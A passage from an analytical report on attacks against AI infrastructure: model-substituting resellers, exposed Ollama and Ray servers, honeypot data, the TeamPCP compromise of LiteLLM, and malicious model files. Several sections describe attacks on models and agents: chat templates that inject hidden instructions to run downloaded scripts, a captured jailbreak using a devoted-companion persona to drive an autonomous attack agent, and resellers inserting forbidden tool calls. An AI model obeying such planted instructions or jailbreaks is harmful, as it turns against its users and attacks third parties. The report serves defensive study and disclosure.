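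Some of the mismatches are odd, though. In four of the 11, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, for example GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. This wouldn't normally save a reseller money, but one that runs on stolen keys might do it anyway, because it pays for neither model and can send a request to whatever still works. In two other cases, the answers sold as GPT-5 matched a small Chinese model but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, where so small a model should have done far worse. The service may have switched between models, or the fingerprinting may have misidentified the substitute.

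Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the clearest loss of quality, even though it passed the fingerprint test. It answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers supplied the real model but turned off or shortened its step-by-step reasoning to save money. That would explain why it passed the fingerprint test but did badly on hard questions, though they couldn't confirm it from outside.

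*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more resellers and newer models. The researchers bought access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both from 20 services, ten of which charged less than the official price. For each model, they picked 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times through the reseller and five times through the official service, and flagged the reseller if the difference in accuracy was too large to attribute to chance.

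Seven of the ten cheap services were flagged, compared with two of the ten others. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), so the result is only suggestive. At one of the worst services, the model labeled "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the real one.

The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Six services failed both times, while others passed once and failed once. One that charged the full price did well in the first round. In the second, it sometimes answered a question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature correctly and sometimes replied that the prize had not yet been awarded. Part of its traffic may have been going to an older model.

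Passing a test for model substitution is weak evidence that a service is honest. In simulations, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. It detected a less similar substitute, Claude Haiku 4.5, every time. Failing the test doesn't prove substitution, since a reseller can also spoil a model's answers by adding its own instructions.

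The two studies seem to disagree about price. Zhang and colleagues found that price did not predict how much accuracy fell, and they say this refutes the idea that more expensive resellers are more faithful. But 24 combinations from three sellers are too few to refute the idea, so the result only fails to support it. Given both studies, I would treat a low price as a warning, but I wouldn't assume that a more expensive reseller is faithful.

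| | Zhang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Resellers tested | 3 of the 17 identified | 20 |
| Main test | does the answer style match the advertised model? | does the reseller's accuracy match the official service's? |
| Main result | 11 of 24 combinations matched another model | 9 of 20 services flagged in the first round |
| When | September to December 2025 | two rounds, 11 to 18 days apart |

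Neither study shows how many of these resellers use stolen keys, because a customer can't see which key the operator uses. Wu and colleagues also left out services that took only cryptocurrency or had no English interface, which probably excluded many of the sellers most likely to depend on theft. An operator who secretly supplies a nearly free model in place of an expensive one has less need to steal access to the expensive one.

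### Buyers as victims

Resellers can also bill for more tokens than the customer sent, which a comparison of prices per token would not reveal. When Wu and colleagues sent the same short question to the official service and to several resellers, the official service counted 36 input tokens and one reseller counted 4,418. That reseller classed most of them as cached, a category that providers may bill at a different rate. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens per request. They may have added long hidden instructions to each prompt or altered the count. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of these five, and it did charge for the extra tokens.

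The greater danger is to privacy. Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the reseller and again on its way to the provider, but the reseller has to decrypt it in between to process it. Prompts to coding assistants often contain a company's unpublished code and sometimes its passwords. Unit 42 warns that operators may search customers' sessions for sensitive data and then target those customers. A configuration file pasted into a prompt could give the operator another key to sell. Tests like those of Wu and colleagues can't detect whether a reseller copies prompts, since one that does can return the same answers as one that deletes them. Someone who wants to copy a model's abilities can also buy access through a transfer station or collect the answers that pass through it.

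A reseller can also change the model's answers, which matters more when an agent acts on them. Wu and colleagues examined 3,332 responses to harmless requests for code and set-up help and found no malicious additions. This is reassuring about routine use, but an attacker might tamper only with responses to customers who have something worth stealing. Wu and colleagues also cite a study of agents with tools and credentials, which did find malicious edits.

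The researchers did find that four services returned instructions to use a tool when the request had explicitly forbidden it. There were 30 such instructions in the first round, 24 from a single service, and none in the second. The tool was a dummy that did nothing, and the cause may have been careless software rather than malice. But an agent that carries out every instruction it receives would have used the tool despite its owner's restriction. They advise developers to enforce such restrictions in their own software, where a reseller can't remove them.

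### What the defences stop

The figures above allow a rough comparison of the main defences. Suppose a credential leaks the moment its owner creates it, a thief starts using it 17 minutes later, and the thief spends $125,000 an hour for eight hours before the owner notices. The delay and the spending rate come from Entro's experiment and Google's case, so this example is worse than a typical theft.

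| Protection | Owner's loss |
|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 |
| Credential expires after 12 hours | $1,000,000 |
| Credential expires after one hour | about $90,000 |
| Credential expires after 15 minutes | nothing |
| Automatic cap of $5,000 a day | $5,000, or $10,000 if the theft runs past midnight |
| Key works only from the company's own network | nothing, if the thief is outside it |

A spending cap limits the damage from a stolen key, however it leaked, but doesn't prevent the theft. The cap has to cut off use automatically, because an email alert that someone reads the next morning would have come too late in Google's case. A hard cap also cuts off the owner, so a thief who uses up the day's allowance can take a company's AI product offline. That may be why many businesses prefer alerts, although for a small firm a day without service is surely better than a bill it can't pay. Thieves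 with administrator access remove caps, so the accounts that can change them need the strongest protection. Unit 42 recommends reviewing every account with that power.

Short-lived credentials work well against leaks that a thief discovers late, such as a key in an old code repository, but less well against thieves who react quickly. If the thief in the table starts after two minutes instead of 17, the 15-minute credential costs its owner about $27,000. Short-lived credentials also fail if an intruder can issue new ones, as some did in Google's cases. Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* describes how Amazon introduced simple keys, including long-term ones, to make its model service easier to start using, even though long-lived credentials were a constant source of security incidents among its customers. The new keys open only the model service, so a thief who finds one doesn't get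 the rest of the cloud account.

Network limits most directly target resale. If a key works only from the company's own network, a transfer station elsewhere can't use it, and neither can most people who find a copy on GitHub. The limit doesn't stop an intruder who sends requests from inside the company. It is also awkward for small firms whose developers work from home and whose software runs on rented computers with changing addresses, though a large bill would hurt these firms most.

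Unit 42 also suggests sending all AI traffic through a central gateway, so that individual developers don't hold provider keys and the company can see who is using what. Palo Alto Networks sells such a gateway. The idea is sensible, but keeping many keys in one place can make the gateway an attractive target, as the compromise of LiteLLM showed. I think a small company should set an automatic cap first, then use separate keys with narrow permissions, and add a gateway only when it has too many keys to manage by hand.

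When these measures fail, the owner of the key usually pays. Unit 42 says that victims can do very little to recover the money and that the cost could bankrupt smaller businesses. In METR's case, the developer that had donated the credits bore the cost instead. A provider that collects the full bill earns revenue from the theft, so it has little financial reason to make caps automatic or to question a sudden hundredfold rise in use. But if providers had to absorb every bill, some customers would take less care of their keys, and a few would run up charges themselves and report a theft. A fair compromise might make the owner liable up to a modest multiple of normal spending and the provider liable above it, because by that point the provider can see that something is wrong and is best placed to stop it.

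## Attacks on exposed model servers and computing clusters

The most common kind of exposed endpoint is a server running Ollama, a free program for running downloadable models on one's own computer. Ollama doesn't require a password. This does little harm by default, because Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, according to *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys. But an owner who wants to reach the model from a second computer has to change one setting, and then anyone on the internet can reach it unless a firewall blocks outside connections.

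The owners who leave their servers exposed are mostly developers, researchers and hobbyists who follow a quick-start guide and move on, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). LeakIX calls it absurd to blame them and says that safe defaults are the software maker's job. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes Ollama's default configuration as open to the public internet. That seems to be wrong, since SentinelLABS and *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) both say that the server accepts only local connections by default. However, *InferD* adds that Ollama's own documentation tells people who want to share a model among several users to open the server to every network. The maker could require a password only when an owner opens the server to other machines, which would not affect people who use it on a single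 computer.

Ray, which spreads AI work across a cluster of connected computers, is built on the same assumption, stated more openly. Its documentation says that the control dashboard has no login by design and that the operator's firewall should keep strangers out. Hammouchi and Lenzini write that attackers in the ShadowRay campaign exploited Ray clusters without this protection. The security company Oligo, which reported the campaign in 2024, called it the first known to target AI workloads. Open clusters seem to be much rarer than open Ollama servers, since Hou and colleagues found only 365 services running Ray's model-serving component, compared with 155,423 running Ollama. But a cluster can be far more valuable to an intruder because it provides many machines at once. A software update also won't fix the problem as long as Ray's maker regards the missing login as intended.

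### How many servers are open

Hou and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 programs that people use to run language models or build on them. On 20 April 2025 it listed 320,102 services. When the researchers checked samples by hand, about 3% were something else. The total also includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool, and one owner can account for thousands of services. For example, a single domain had 6,206 services behind two internet addresses.

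Many of these services also reject requests sent without a password. Open WebUI and Gradio, two programs that provide a web page for using a model, answered fewer than one in 1,000 such requests, while Ollama answered more than 35%. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, put Ollama's figure at 80%. If these rates applied to servers rather than requests, there would be about 54,000 usable Ollama servers by the later figure and 125,000 by the earlier one, so the number is very uncertain even in the most thorough study.

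Totals collected over a long period need a different correction, because the servers counted were not all online at once. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a study in which Xu and colleagues observed 152,137 Ollama endpoints over 362 days. SentinelLABS observed 175,108 over 293 days. In SentinelLABS's data, 36% appeared only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times produced about three-quarters of all sightings. That 13% is about 23,000 servers, the ones a thief could rely on. The number is close to the 20,000 to 25,000 that Shodan, another search engine for connected machines, listed in 2026.

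It is harder to say how fast the number is growing. In September 2025, Cisco's researchers ran a Shodan search that found 1,139 open Ollama servers. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the security blog insecurestack repeated the search, which by April 2026 found more than 25,000. The blogger concedes that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama but doubts that this explains a 22-fold increase. Better recognition may still explain most of the increase, because Cisco's search almost certainly missed the great majority of servers. FOFA had listed 155,423 Ollama services five months before that search.

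The highest estimate comes from the security company Cyera, which warned in May 2026 that a flaw could affect more than 300,000 open Ollama servers, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026). An attacker can send a specially made model file that causes the server to read past the end of the file and reveal other data in its memory. The server's owner can therefore lose private data as well as computing time.

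### From a scan to a sale

Attackers rarely have to hunt for open servers, because Shodan and Censys publish searchable lists of them. Cohen and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security report in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* that attempts to exploit a server begin within hours of its appearance in these lists. They describe a business in which bots catalogue the open servers and a second system tests each one by trying placeholder keys, listing the available models and checking the quality of the answers. Access is then sold through the cut-price marketplace mentioned earlier, which offered models from more than 30 providers.

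Cohen and Fogel traced the testing to infrastructure tied to the marketplace, which is a fairly strong link. The link to the scanning is weaker. The tests came two to eight hours after public scans on average, but the researchers acknowledge that this would also happen if the marketplace simply read the public lists. They attribute the operation to someone who uses the alias Hecker, because the marketplace's administration page displayed that name and its technical settings matched those of another service. This identifies only an alias, and anyone who controls a web page can put a name on it. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) repeats the outline but cites Pillar, so it is not independent confirmation.

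More than one group produced the traffic. Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from what Cohen and Fogel believe was a separate group looking for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which connect a model to files, databases and other tools. An intruder who reaches an MCP server may be able to use those tools directly, without going through the model.

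A few busy machines can also dominate such totals. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes two addresses that started 80,469 sessions in eleven days from 28 December 2025, more than twice as many as Pillar recorded in its whole investigation. The sessions tested more than 73 model endpoints for misconfigured gateways that might allow free use of commercial models.

Gateways make sense as a target because the models on most open Ollama servers aren't worth much. Visitors to Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy mostly asked for versions of Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen small enough to run on a home graphics card. In the test from the second section, c is close to zero for a server with no password, but V is also low because a buyer can get the same models cheaply elsewhere. A thief who can't sell the models' answers can still mine cryptocurrency on the processor or search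 the machine for credentials.

Open servers may be more useful to attackers if their models are connected to other software. SentinelLABS found that 48% of the servers advertised the ability to use tools, and considers this the most serious risk because an intruder might be able to run programs or read company documents. But a server advertises what its model supports, whether or not the owner has connected any tools, so the number of dangerous servers is probably much lower.

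### What the decoys recorded

Elzer and colleagues built Ollure, a honeypot that imitates Ollama without running a model. They ran two versions of it in both a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and a university network. The simpler version gave fixed answers, while the other kept track of each visitor's session, did simple sums and repeated words on request. Both delayed their answers to match the speed of a real server. In 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, the four decoys logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses.

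| What the visitor asked for | Interactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the models or the software version | 230,841 | 79% |
| Output from a model | 56,063 | 19% |
| Downloading, creating, uploading or deleting a model | 3,983 | 1% |

Most visitors who sent prompts seemed to be checking that a model was really there. More than half of the prompts were arithmetic problems, such as seven times eight. Others asked for the capital of France or for a string of letters to be reversed. Only 19 asked for something plainly harmful, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

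In 172 cases, the visitor sent standing instructions telling the model to pretend to be one of two much more capable Chinese models. Elzer and colleagues don't offer a motive, but this may be a sign of resale, since the instructions would help a reseller pass off a small stolen model as an expensive one. The previous section describes this kind of substitution.

Few requests were real attempts at exploitation. In 55, the visitor supplied a file path where Ollama expects a model's name, to try to make the server reveal cloud credentials, login keys or its password file. Another 41 supplied a web or network address instead. Some of these would have made the server contact the attacker, revealing that it was vulnerable, while others pointed to private services on the owner's network or to unknown models for the server to download. In 29 requests, someone tried to create a new model under the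 name of a well-known one, which could fool the owner into using it. Another 27 contained "begware", which changes a model's instructions so that it asks users for a Bitcoin donation. These four categories total about 150 requests, or roughly one in 2,000. Visitors also tried to plant cryptocurrency miners, and some asked the model to reveal passwords or earlier conversations.

A typical visitor sent two or three requests to a decoy, but one address sent 63,690. The simple decoy in Frankfurt recorded 156,169 interactions, while the more elaborate one at the university recorded 20,465. Because two decoys in the same study differed by a factor of nearly eight, a larger total in a later study would be poor evidence that attacks had increased.

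Hammouchi and Lenzini's InferD covered more kinds of software but received less traffic. For eight weeks between May and July 2026, it imitated 14 services on a single server and received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. 71% of the addresses sent only one request.

The main attack InferD recorded used a tool for harvesting cloud credentials. Three addresses sent the tool in 601 requests to a decoy of LiteLLM, the gateway described earlier. LiteLLM lets users test the connection to an outside tool by starting whatever program the request specifies. The attackers used this feature to submit their own program, which would have searched the machine for about 80 named secrets, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Slack and the payment company Stripe. It would then have used any cloud identity it found to open the owner's password stores. The program would have returned everything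 it found inside what looked like a normal reply from the tool, so a company that watches only for suspicious outgoing connections would have missed the theft.

The first version of the tool came from a mobile network in Tunisia. Three days later, a longer version that also covered Microsoft's cloud arrived from two addresses in a German data centre, so somebody was still developing it. The tool looked for more than AI keys, so the attacker probably wanted the AI gateway mainly as a way into the rest of the company's cloud. It found nothing, because InferD never runs what visitors send.

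### What a decoy can't show

A honeypot records what visitors do but not why. Besides the two busy addresses, GreyNoise recorded a campaign over Christmas 2025 from 62 addresses in 27 countries. Almost all the traffic had the same technical fingerprint, and it tested whether servers could be made to contact an outside machine. GreyNoise concluded that it was probably the work of security researchers or bug bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting flaws, but criminals could have sent the same requests. The purpose of the information requests that made up 79% of Ollure's traffic is also unclear, since Shodan and Censys have to send such requests to compile their lists.

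The attackers are also hard to identify. Requests from the three addresses that sent InferD the credential harvester carried the same unusual software label. This suggests a shared tool, but Hammouchi and Lenzini can't tell whether one operator or several used it. Attackers can also rent servers in any country, so source addresses are weak evidence of where they live.

Decoys can't measure losses either, because they contain nothing worth stealing. InferD included fake keys that would have raised an alarm if used, but nobody used them. Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute this to not having placed the keys where thieves collect them, so the result doesn't show that thieves ignore the keys they find.

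Decoys may also miss the most capable attackers. Hammouchi and Lenzini accept that a visitor can expose InferD by asking a question that requires reasoning, but they expect only a small, sophisticated minority to try. Ollure's visitors sent tens of thousands of arithmetic problems, which suggests that even simple scanners test for a working model, although a few persistent visitors may have sent most of the problems. A decoy with fixed answers fails such a test. If the scanner then moves on, researchers don't see what it would have done next.

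### Gateways full of keys

In April 2026 LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed a flaw in how the gateway checks keys. The gateway copied whatever key a visitor supplied straight into a database query, so an attacker could supply a database command instead and read its stored secrets without logging in. (This is separate from TeamPCP's compromise of the LiteLLM package.) *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) describes the first attempt to exploit the flaw observed by Sysdig, where Clark directs threat research. The attacker went directly to the three database tables that hold the gateway's own keys, its keys to paid model services and its configuration secrets. When one table name failed, the attacker retried it with LiteLLM's exact capitalization. Clark concludes that the attacker had either studied LiteLLM's database design or had help from a language model.

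Sophos cites this case as a flaw that attackers exploited within 36 hours of disclosure. In Clark's timeline, the 36 hours run from when GitHub added the warning to its global database, which many automatic alerts rely on. LiteLLM's maintainers had published the warning on their own page almost four days earlier, so the full gap was about five days and seven hours. Clark also saw an attempted theft rather than a confirmed one, because nobody went on to use a stolen key. The 36-hour figure is still the relevant one for companies that wait for an automatic alert, and it left them little time to install an update, especially since the period ended early on a Sunday morning.

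In *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface*, Arribas Lopez (2026), an analyst at the security company Darktrace, describes a much cruder attack on a real company's gateway. On 12 June 2026, Darktrace noticed that a customer's LiteLLM server was mining cryptocurrency. The server accepted remote login attempts from anywhere on the internet, and a flood of short connections suggested that someone had been guessing passwords. Darktrace couldn't confirm that the intruder got in that way, and it found no link to LiteLLM's published flaws.

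The server had permission to use Amazon's hosted models, and that access might well have been worth more than the mining. The intruder may never have realised what kind of machine it was. This is a borderline case under the rule in the first section, because the intruder took over part of an AI service but apparently didn't use the AI. The next day, somebody tried and failed to list and run Amazon's models using another of the customer's accounts. Darktrace couldn't establish whether the two events were connected.

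### When a stolen model plans the next attack

In the summer of 2026, a decoy belonging to the security company Symantec received the full instructions for an AI agent that runs on other people's models. The attackers had the program that carries out the agent's commands and wanted to use an unprotected model to choose the commands. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the instructions directed the model to look for new targets, break into common web software, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners. The model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The request listed about 74 tools, including some for controlling a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

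The instructions also contained a jailbreak. One part described reading keys and configuration files as ordinary development work. Another told the model to play a fictional companion who was devoted to the operator and would regard any refusal as a betrayal. Markovic says the jailbreak was meant for commercial models, which an attacker can reach through a company's open gateway. That is plausible, because the small models on most open Ollama servers would probably lose track of such a task long before step 100,000.

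This is the reinforcing pattern from the second section, with an open server instead of a stolen key. Symantec's decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so the case shows what the attackers intended but not whether the agent worked. A second request arrived the next day from a different address, with a hidden script for installing a miner. The script seemed designed for camera servers.

Other decoys give mixed evidence on how common this is. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an attacker who used an exposed endpoint to run Strix, an AI agent for security testing, against a live French shopping site, and told it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Yet Elzer and colleagues saw no attempt to use Ollure against third parties in 84 days, at about the time Symantec captured its agent. Such attacks may still be rare, or the attackers may test servers with something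 harder than arithmetic and avoid those that fail.

Anyone who sends prompts to a stranger's server reveals them to whoever runs it, which is how Symantec obtained the attackers' instructions. Innocent users can expose their data this way too. In August 2026, SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reported that someone had added a decoy to a service offering "free" language models. A real coding agent connected to the decoy and sent its session history, the output of commands it had run on the user's files, and a list of its tools. The decoy sent no commands back, but a criminal running the same server could have told the agent to use those tools.

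## Malicious software packages and model files

Attackers can also get onto a developer's computer through something the developer installs. They may take over a software package that AI developers use and make it copy every credential it can find. Or they may publish a model that carries the attack in its file, in the code supplied with it or in the script that formats each prompt. Malicious packages have caused more confirmed harm than malicious models so far, mostly because of one group.

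### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

TeamPCP's campaign started with Trivy, a free scanner that developers use to check their software for known flaws. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how the group used one of the Trivy project's automated accounts to publish a poisoned release on 19 March 2026. The group also attached malicious code to 75 of the 76 version labels of the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub, so even a project set to use a specific older version would probably receive malicious code.

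*TeamPCP shows why package cleanup is not containment* (Wes, 2026), an analysis for the threat intelligence service AlphaHunt, reports that the exposure lasted between three and twelve hours, depending on the component. That isn't long, but many projects run Trivy automatically whenever they change their code, on the same system that builds and publishes new releases. That system often holds the publishing keys, which malicious code inside the scanner can read even though the scanner itself only needs to read the project's code.

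LiteLLM's maintainers ran Trivy in this way, and the attackers probably got in through it, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). They seem to have stolen the credentials for LiteLLM's account at PyPI, Python's public package index, and uploaded their own versions of the package. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a developer who checked it would have found nothing wrong. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out the connection with Trivy the same day in a post to a public mailing list, *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*. A day later, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) called the connection likely and attributed the attack to TeamPCP.

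Between the two attacks, the group released a worm among JavaScript packages and compromised a second security scanner, Checkmarx's KICS. It also registered a web address resembling LiteLLM's, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March it published LiteLLM version 1.82.7, and 13 minutes later version 1.82.8. The first carried the malicious code in the gateway component. The second added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the theft could begin even if the developer never opened LiteLLM.

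The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys that developers use to log in to remote servers, and any secrets stored in the computer's settings. It encrypted what it found and sent it to the lookalike address. Because of a mistake by the attackers, the startup file caused the malware to launch more and more copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose researchers then discovered the attack. Without this mistake, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

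The attackers acted openly once researchers had found the malware. According to OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP LiteLLM PyPI supply chain attack*, they put a boast naming TeamPCP in the descriptions of 15 of the company's GitHub projects within three seconds, then overwrote the front pages of 182 projects in a maintainer's personal account within two minutes. About an hour later, more than 50 bot accounts posted comments under the security warnings to bury them. Whoever wrote the boast controlled the maintainer's account, so it is better evidence of who was responsible than a claim on a forum, though someone else could have used TeamPCP's name.

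LiteLLM says that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, until roughly 11:20. Integrity360 dates the discovery to 11:48, which is hard to reconcile with that account, and LiteLLM's notice warns everyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00. A company deciding whether to replace its credentials should use the 16:00 cutoff. It should also check its other software for LiteLLM, because many agent frameworks install the package automatically.

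### From stolen credentials to ransomware

In late March, TeamPCP and a ransomware group called Vect announced a partnership. TeamPCP would supply stolen credentials and data, and Vect would use its ransomware on the victims. The announcement alone is weak evidence, because criminals exaggerate such claims to attract partners and frighten victims. But Wes cites a report in which Sophos says it verified at least one Vect attack that used credentials from TeamPCP.

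The evidence about victims varies a great deal in quality.

| Victim | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Attackers published malicious versions of its package | LiteLLM |
| Checkmarx | Intruders got into its GitHub account through the Trivy attack, and data appeared on the dark web | Checkmarx |
| An unnamed organisation | Vect deployed ransomware with TeamPCP's credentials | Sophos |
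| Guesty and S&P Global | Vect claimed them as victims, and the monitoring company SOCRadar connected the claims with the campaign | only the criminals, as far as the public evidence goes |

The whole sequence, from poisoned package to ransomware, has been confirmed only at the unnamed organisation. Checkmarx confirmed that intruders had got in, but not that Vect encrypted anything. Wes warns analysts to keep these kinds of evidence separate. In July, Wes gave a 72% chance that, by the end of 2026, credible reports would name at least three organisations that had suffered extortion or ransomware through this kind of credential theft.

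More victims could appear long after the packages are gone. PyPI can remove a malicious version in an hour, but cloud passwords the malware has already copied can still work. Owners who deleted the package remain exposed until they replace their credentials. The FBI has warned that TeamPCP's associates may use the stolen credentials well after the original theft. A single infection can lead to several crimes months apart if the thieves pass AI keys to the resellers described earlier and cloud passwords to an extortion gang.

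Under the rule in the first section, the attack on LiteLLM counts as a crime against an AI system, as does the counterfeit PyTorch component, but the attacks on Trivy and KICS do not. Counting the whole campaign would show a large rise in crime against AI systems in March 2026, even though much of the activity involved ordinary software.

### Packages that spread themselves

A malicious package becomes a worm if it can use the credentials it steals to infect other packages. The best-known example is Shai-Hulud, which spread through the JavaScript package index npm in September 2025. It searched each infected computer for the owner's publishing credentials and used them to release infected versions of the owner's other packages. Developers who installed those versions could have their own credentials stolen. If each infection leads to more than one other on average, the number of infections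 keeps growing until the package index intervenes. TeamPCP's worm, CanisterWorm, also spread through npm without anyone directing each step.

These worms reach AI developers because AI packages use the same indexes and tools as other software, not because the worms target AI in particular. This supports the view that growing adoption of AI, rather than a special interest in it, explains many attacks on it.

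Other attackers have compromised AI packages without a worm, perhaps choosing them deliberately. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes a credential stealer in software for building AI agents. Like the one in LiteLLM, it ran whenever Python started. It searched for secrets for Microsoft's cloud and GitHub's automated build system, so the attackers again seem to have wanted the developers' access more than their models.

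Criminals with no interest in AI can also use Hugging Face. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, found that the operator of a malicious npm package stored malware and stolen data there. The stolen data went into private datasets, so the operator didn't need their own server to hold it. Traffic to Hugging Face also looks normal at a company that uses AI. The operator didn't attack a model, so the case falls outside the definition.

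### How a model can carry an attack

Many model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can include running a program, so loading the file is enough to start an attack. heise's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious pickle models that the site's own checks failed to mark as unsafe. One scanner apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle. The two models looked like an experiment, but Rapid7 has since found pickle files on Hugging Face that install remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker control the victim's computer.

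A malicious file presented as a model doesn't need to contain one. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a supposed language model, found in March 2026, that consisted of a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. Even a very small language model is thousands of times larger. The file opened a connection that let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. It had been available for three days and downloaded 108 times, and every scanner on Hugging Face had either passed it or not yet examined it.

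Models can also come with Python code written by their publisher, because a new design may not work with the standard software. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models, runs this code only if the user switches on a setting called "trust_remote_code". In June 2026, the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw that let a malicious configuration file run code even when the setting was off. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) points out that this affected organisations that had followed Hugging Face's advice. An attacker could have used the flaw to steal cloud credentials, according to *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026).

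An attacker can use a model's chat template without running any code during loading. The template is a small script that runs before every reply and combines the user's message, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions into the single piece of text that the model reads. It can also add instructions that the user never sees in the chat window. For example, it could leave most prompts unchanged but add an instruction to recommend a particular website whenever the user asks about banks. This attack doesn't change the model's weights, which hold what it learned in training.

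Researchers at Pillar Security told Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, about this attack in June 2025 and described it publicly in July. Their *LLM backdoors at the inference level* adds that an attacker can make the repository page show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. Pillar later tested the attack on 18 models and four programs for running them. Its *From discovery to large scale validation* argues that anyone who reads the template can easily find the attack, but that few people read it because they don't think of it as code.

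### Five malicious repositories among 3.27 million

Criminals were using the method by November 2026. On 26 November, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones from two accounts. All five repositories held models in GGUF, the usual file format for running a language model on a home computer. The results appear in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), on the malspark project's website.

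An account called Mir2k published two malicious model files. Each had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the programs running the model do not read, so the model worked normally. The trojan could not start by itself. The model's template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of commands, which would extract the trojan from the model file and start it if a user ran them in Windows. The trojan could steal passwords saved in web browsers, target cryptocurrency wallets, record typing and watch through the webcam. It also mined cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

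The other three repositories came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction that told the agent to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

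The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The title of Düzgün's article calls these downloads "2400+ Victims", although its text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German check of the findings, criticises the title and notes that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. One person may download a model several times, and some downloads come from automated systems that never run it.

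The timing reduces the number further. Mir2k uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and added the malicious ones only on the 26th. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) gives 1,488 downloads for one of Mir2k's models and 458 for the other, which makes 1,946 of the 2,428. People who downloaded them before the change received the trojan but not the instructions that would lead them to start it. If, to take invented figures, a quarter of the 1,946 downloads came after the change and one in 50 led somebody to run the command, the result would be

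1,946 × 0.25 × 0.02 ≈ 10 infected computers.

The true number could be higher or even zero, but 2,428 is a poor guide to it.

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories within days. By then the download count had reached 2,807, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. Despite that title, only two of the five contained the trojan. When KIberblick checked on 29 November, a copy of one of timdedid's models was still available from Ollama's library, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

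### Malicious models that the scan would miss

All five malicious repositories held GGUF files, and Faisal says that only 226,310 of the 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories contained any. The rate is therefore about one in 45,000 among repositories with GGUF files, compared with about one in 650,000 overall. The scanning tool checks for suspicious templates and for data hidden in places that the software ignores. It wouldn't detect a malicious Python program beside a fake model, and a scan on a single day can't include repositories that Hugging Face has already removed.

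Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories of that kind between September and October 2026. Antipov's Russian summary of Pluto's research, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026), explains that the attackers imitated small test versions of the model Qwen2, hoping to reach the owners of servers with graphics processors. If an owner allowed the model's own code to run, the code installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of the operating system and removed any rival miners. Some versions also gave the attackers remote access.

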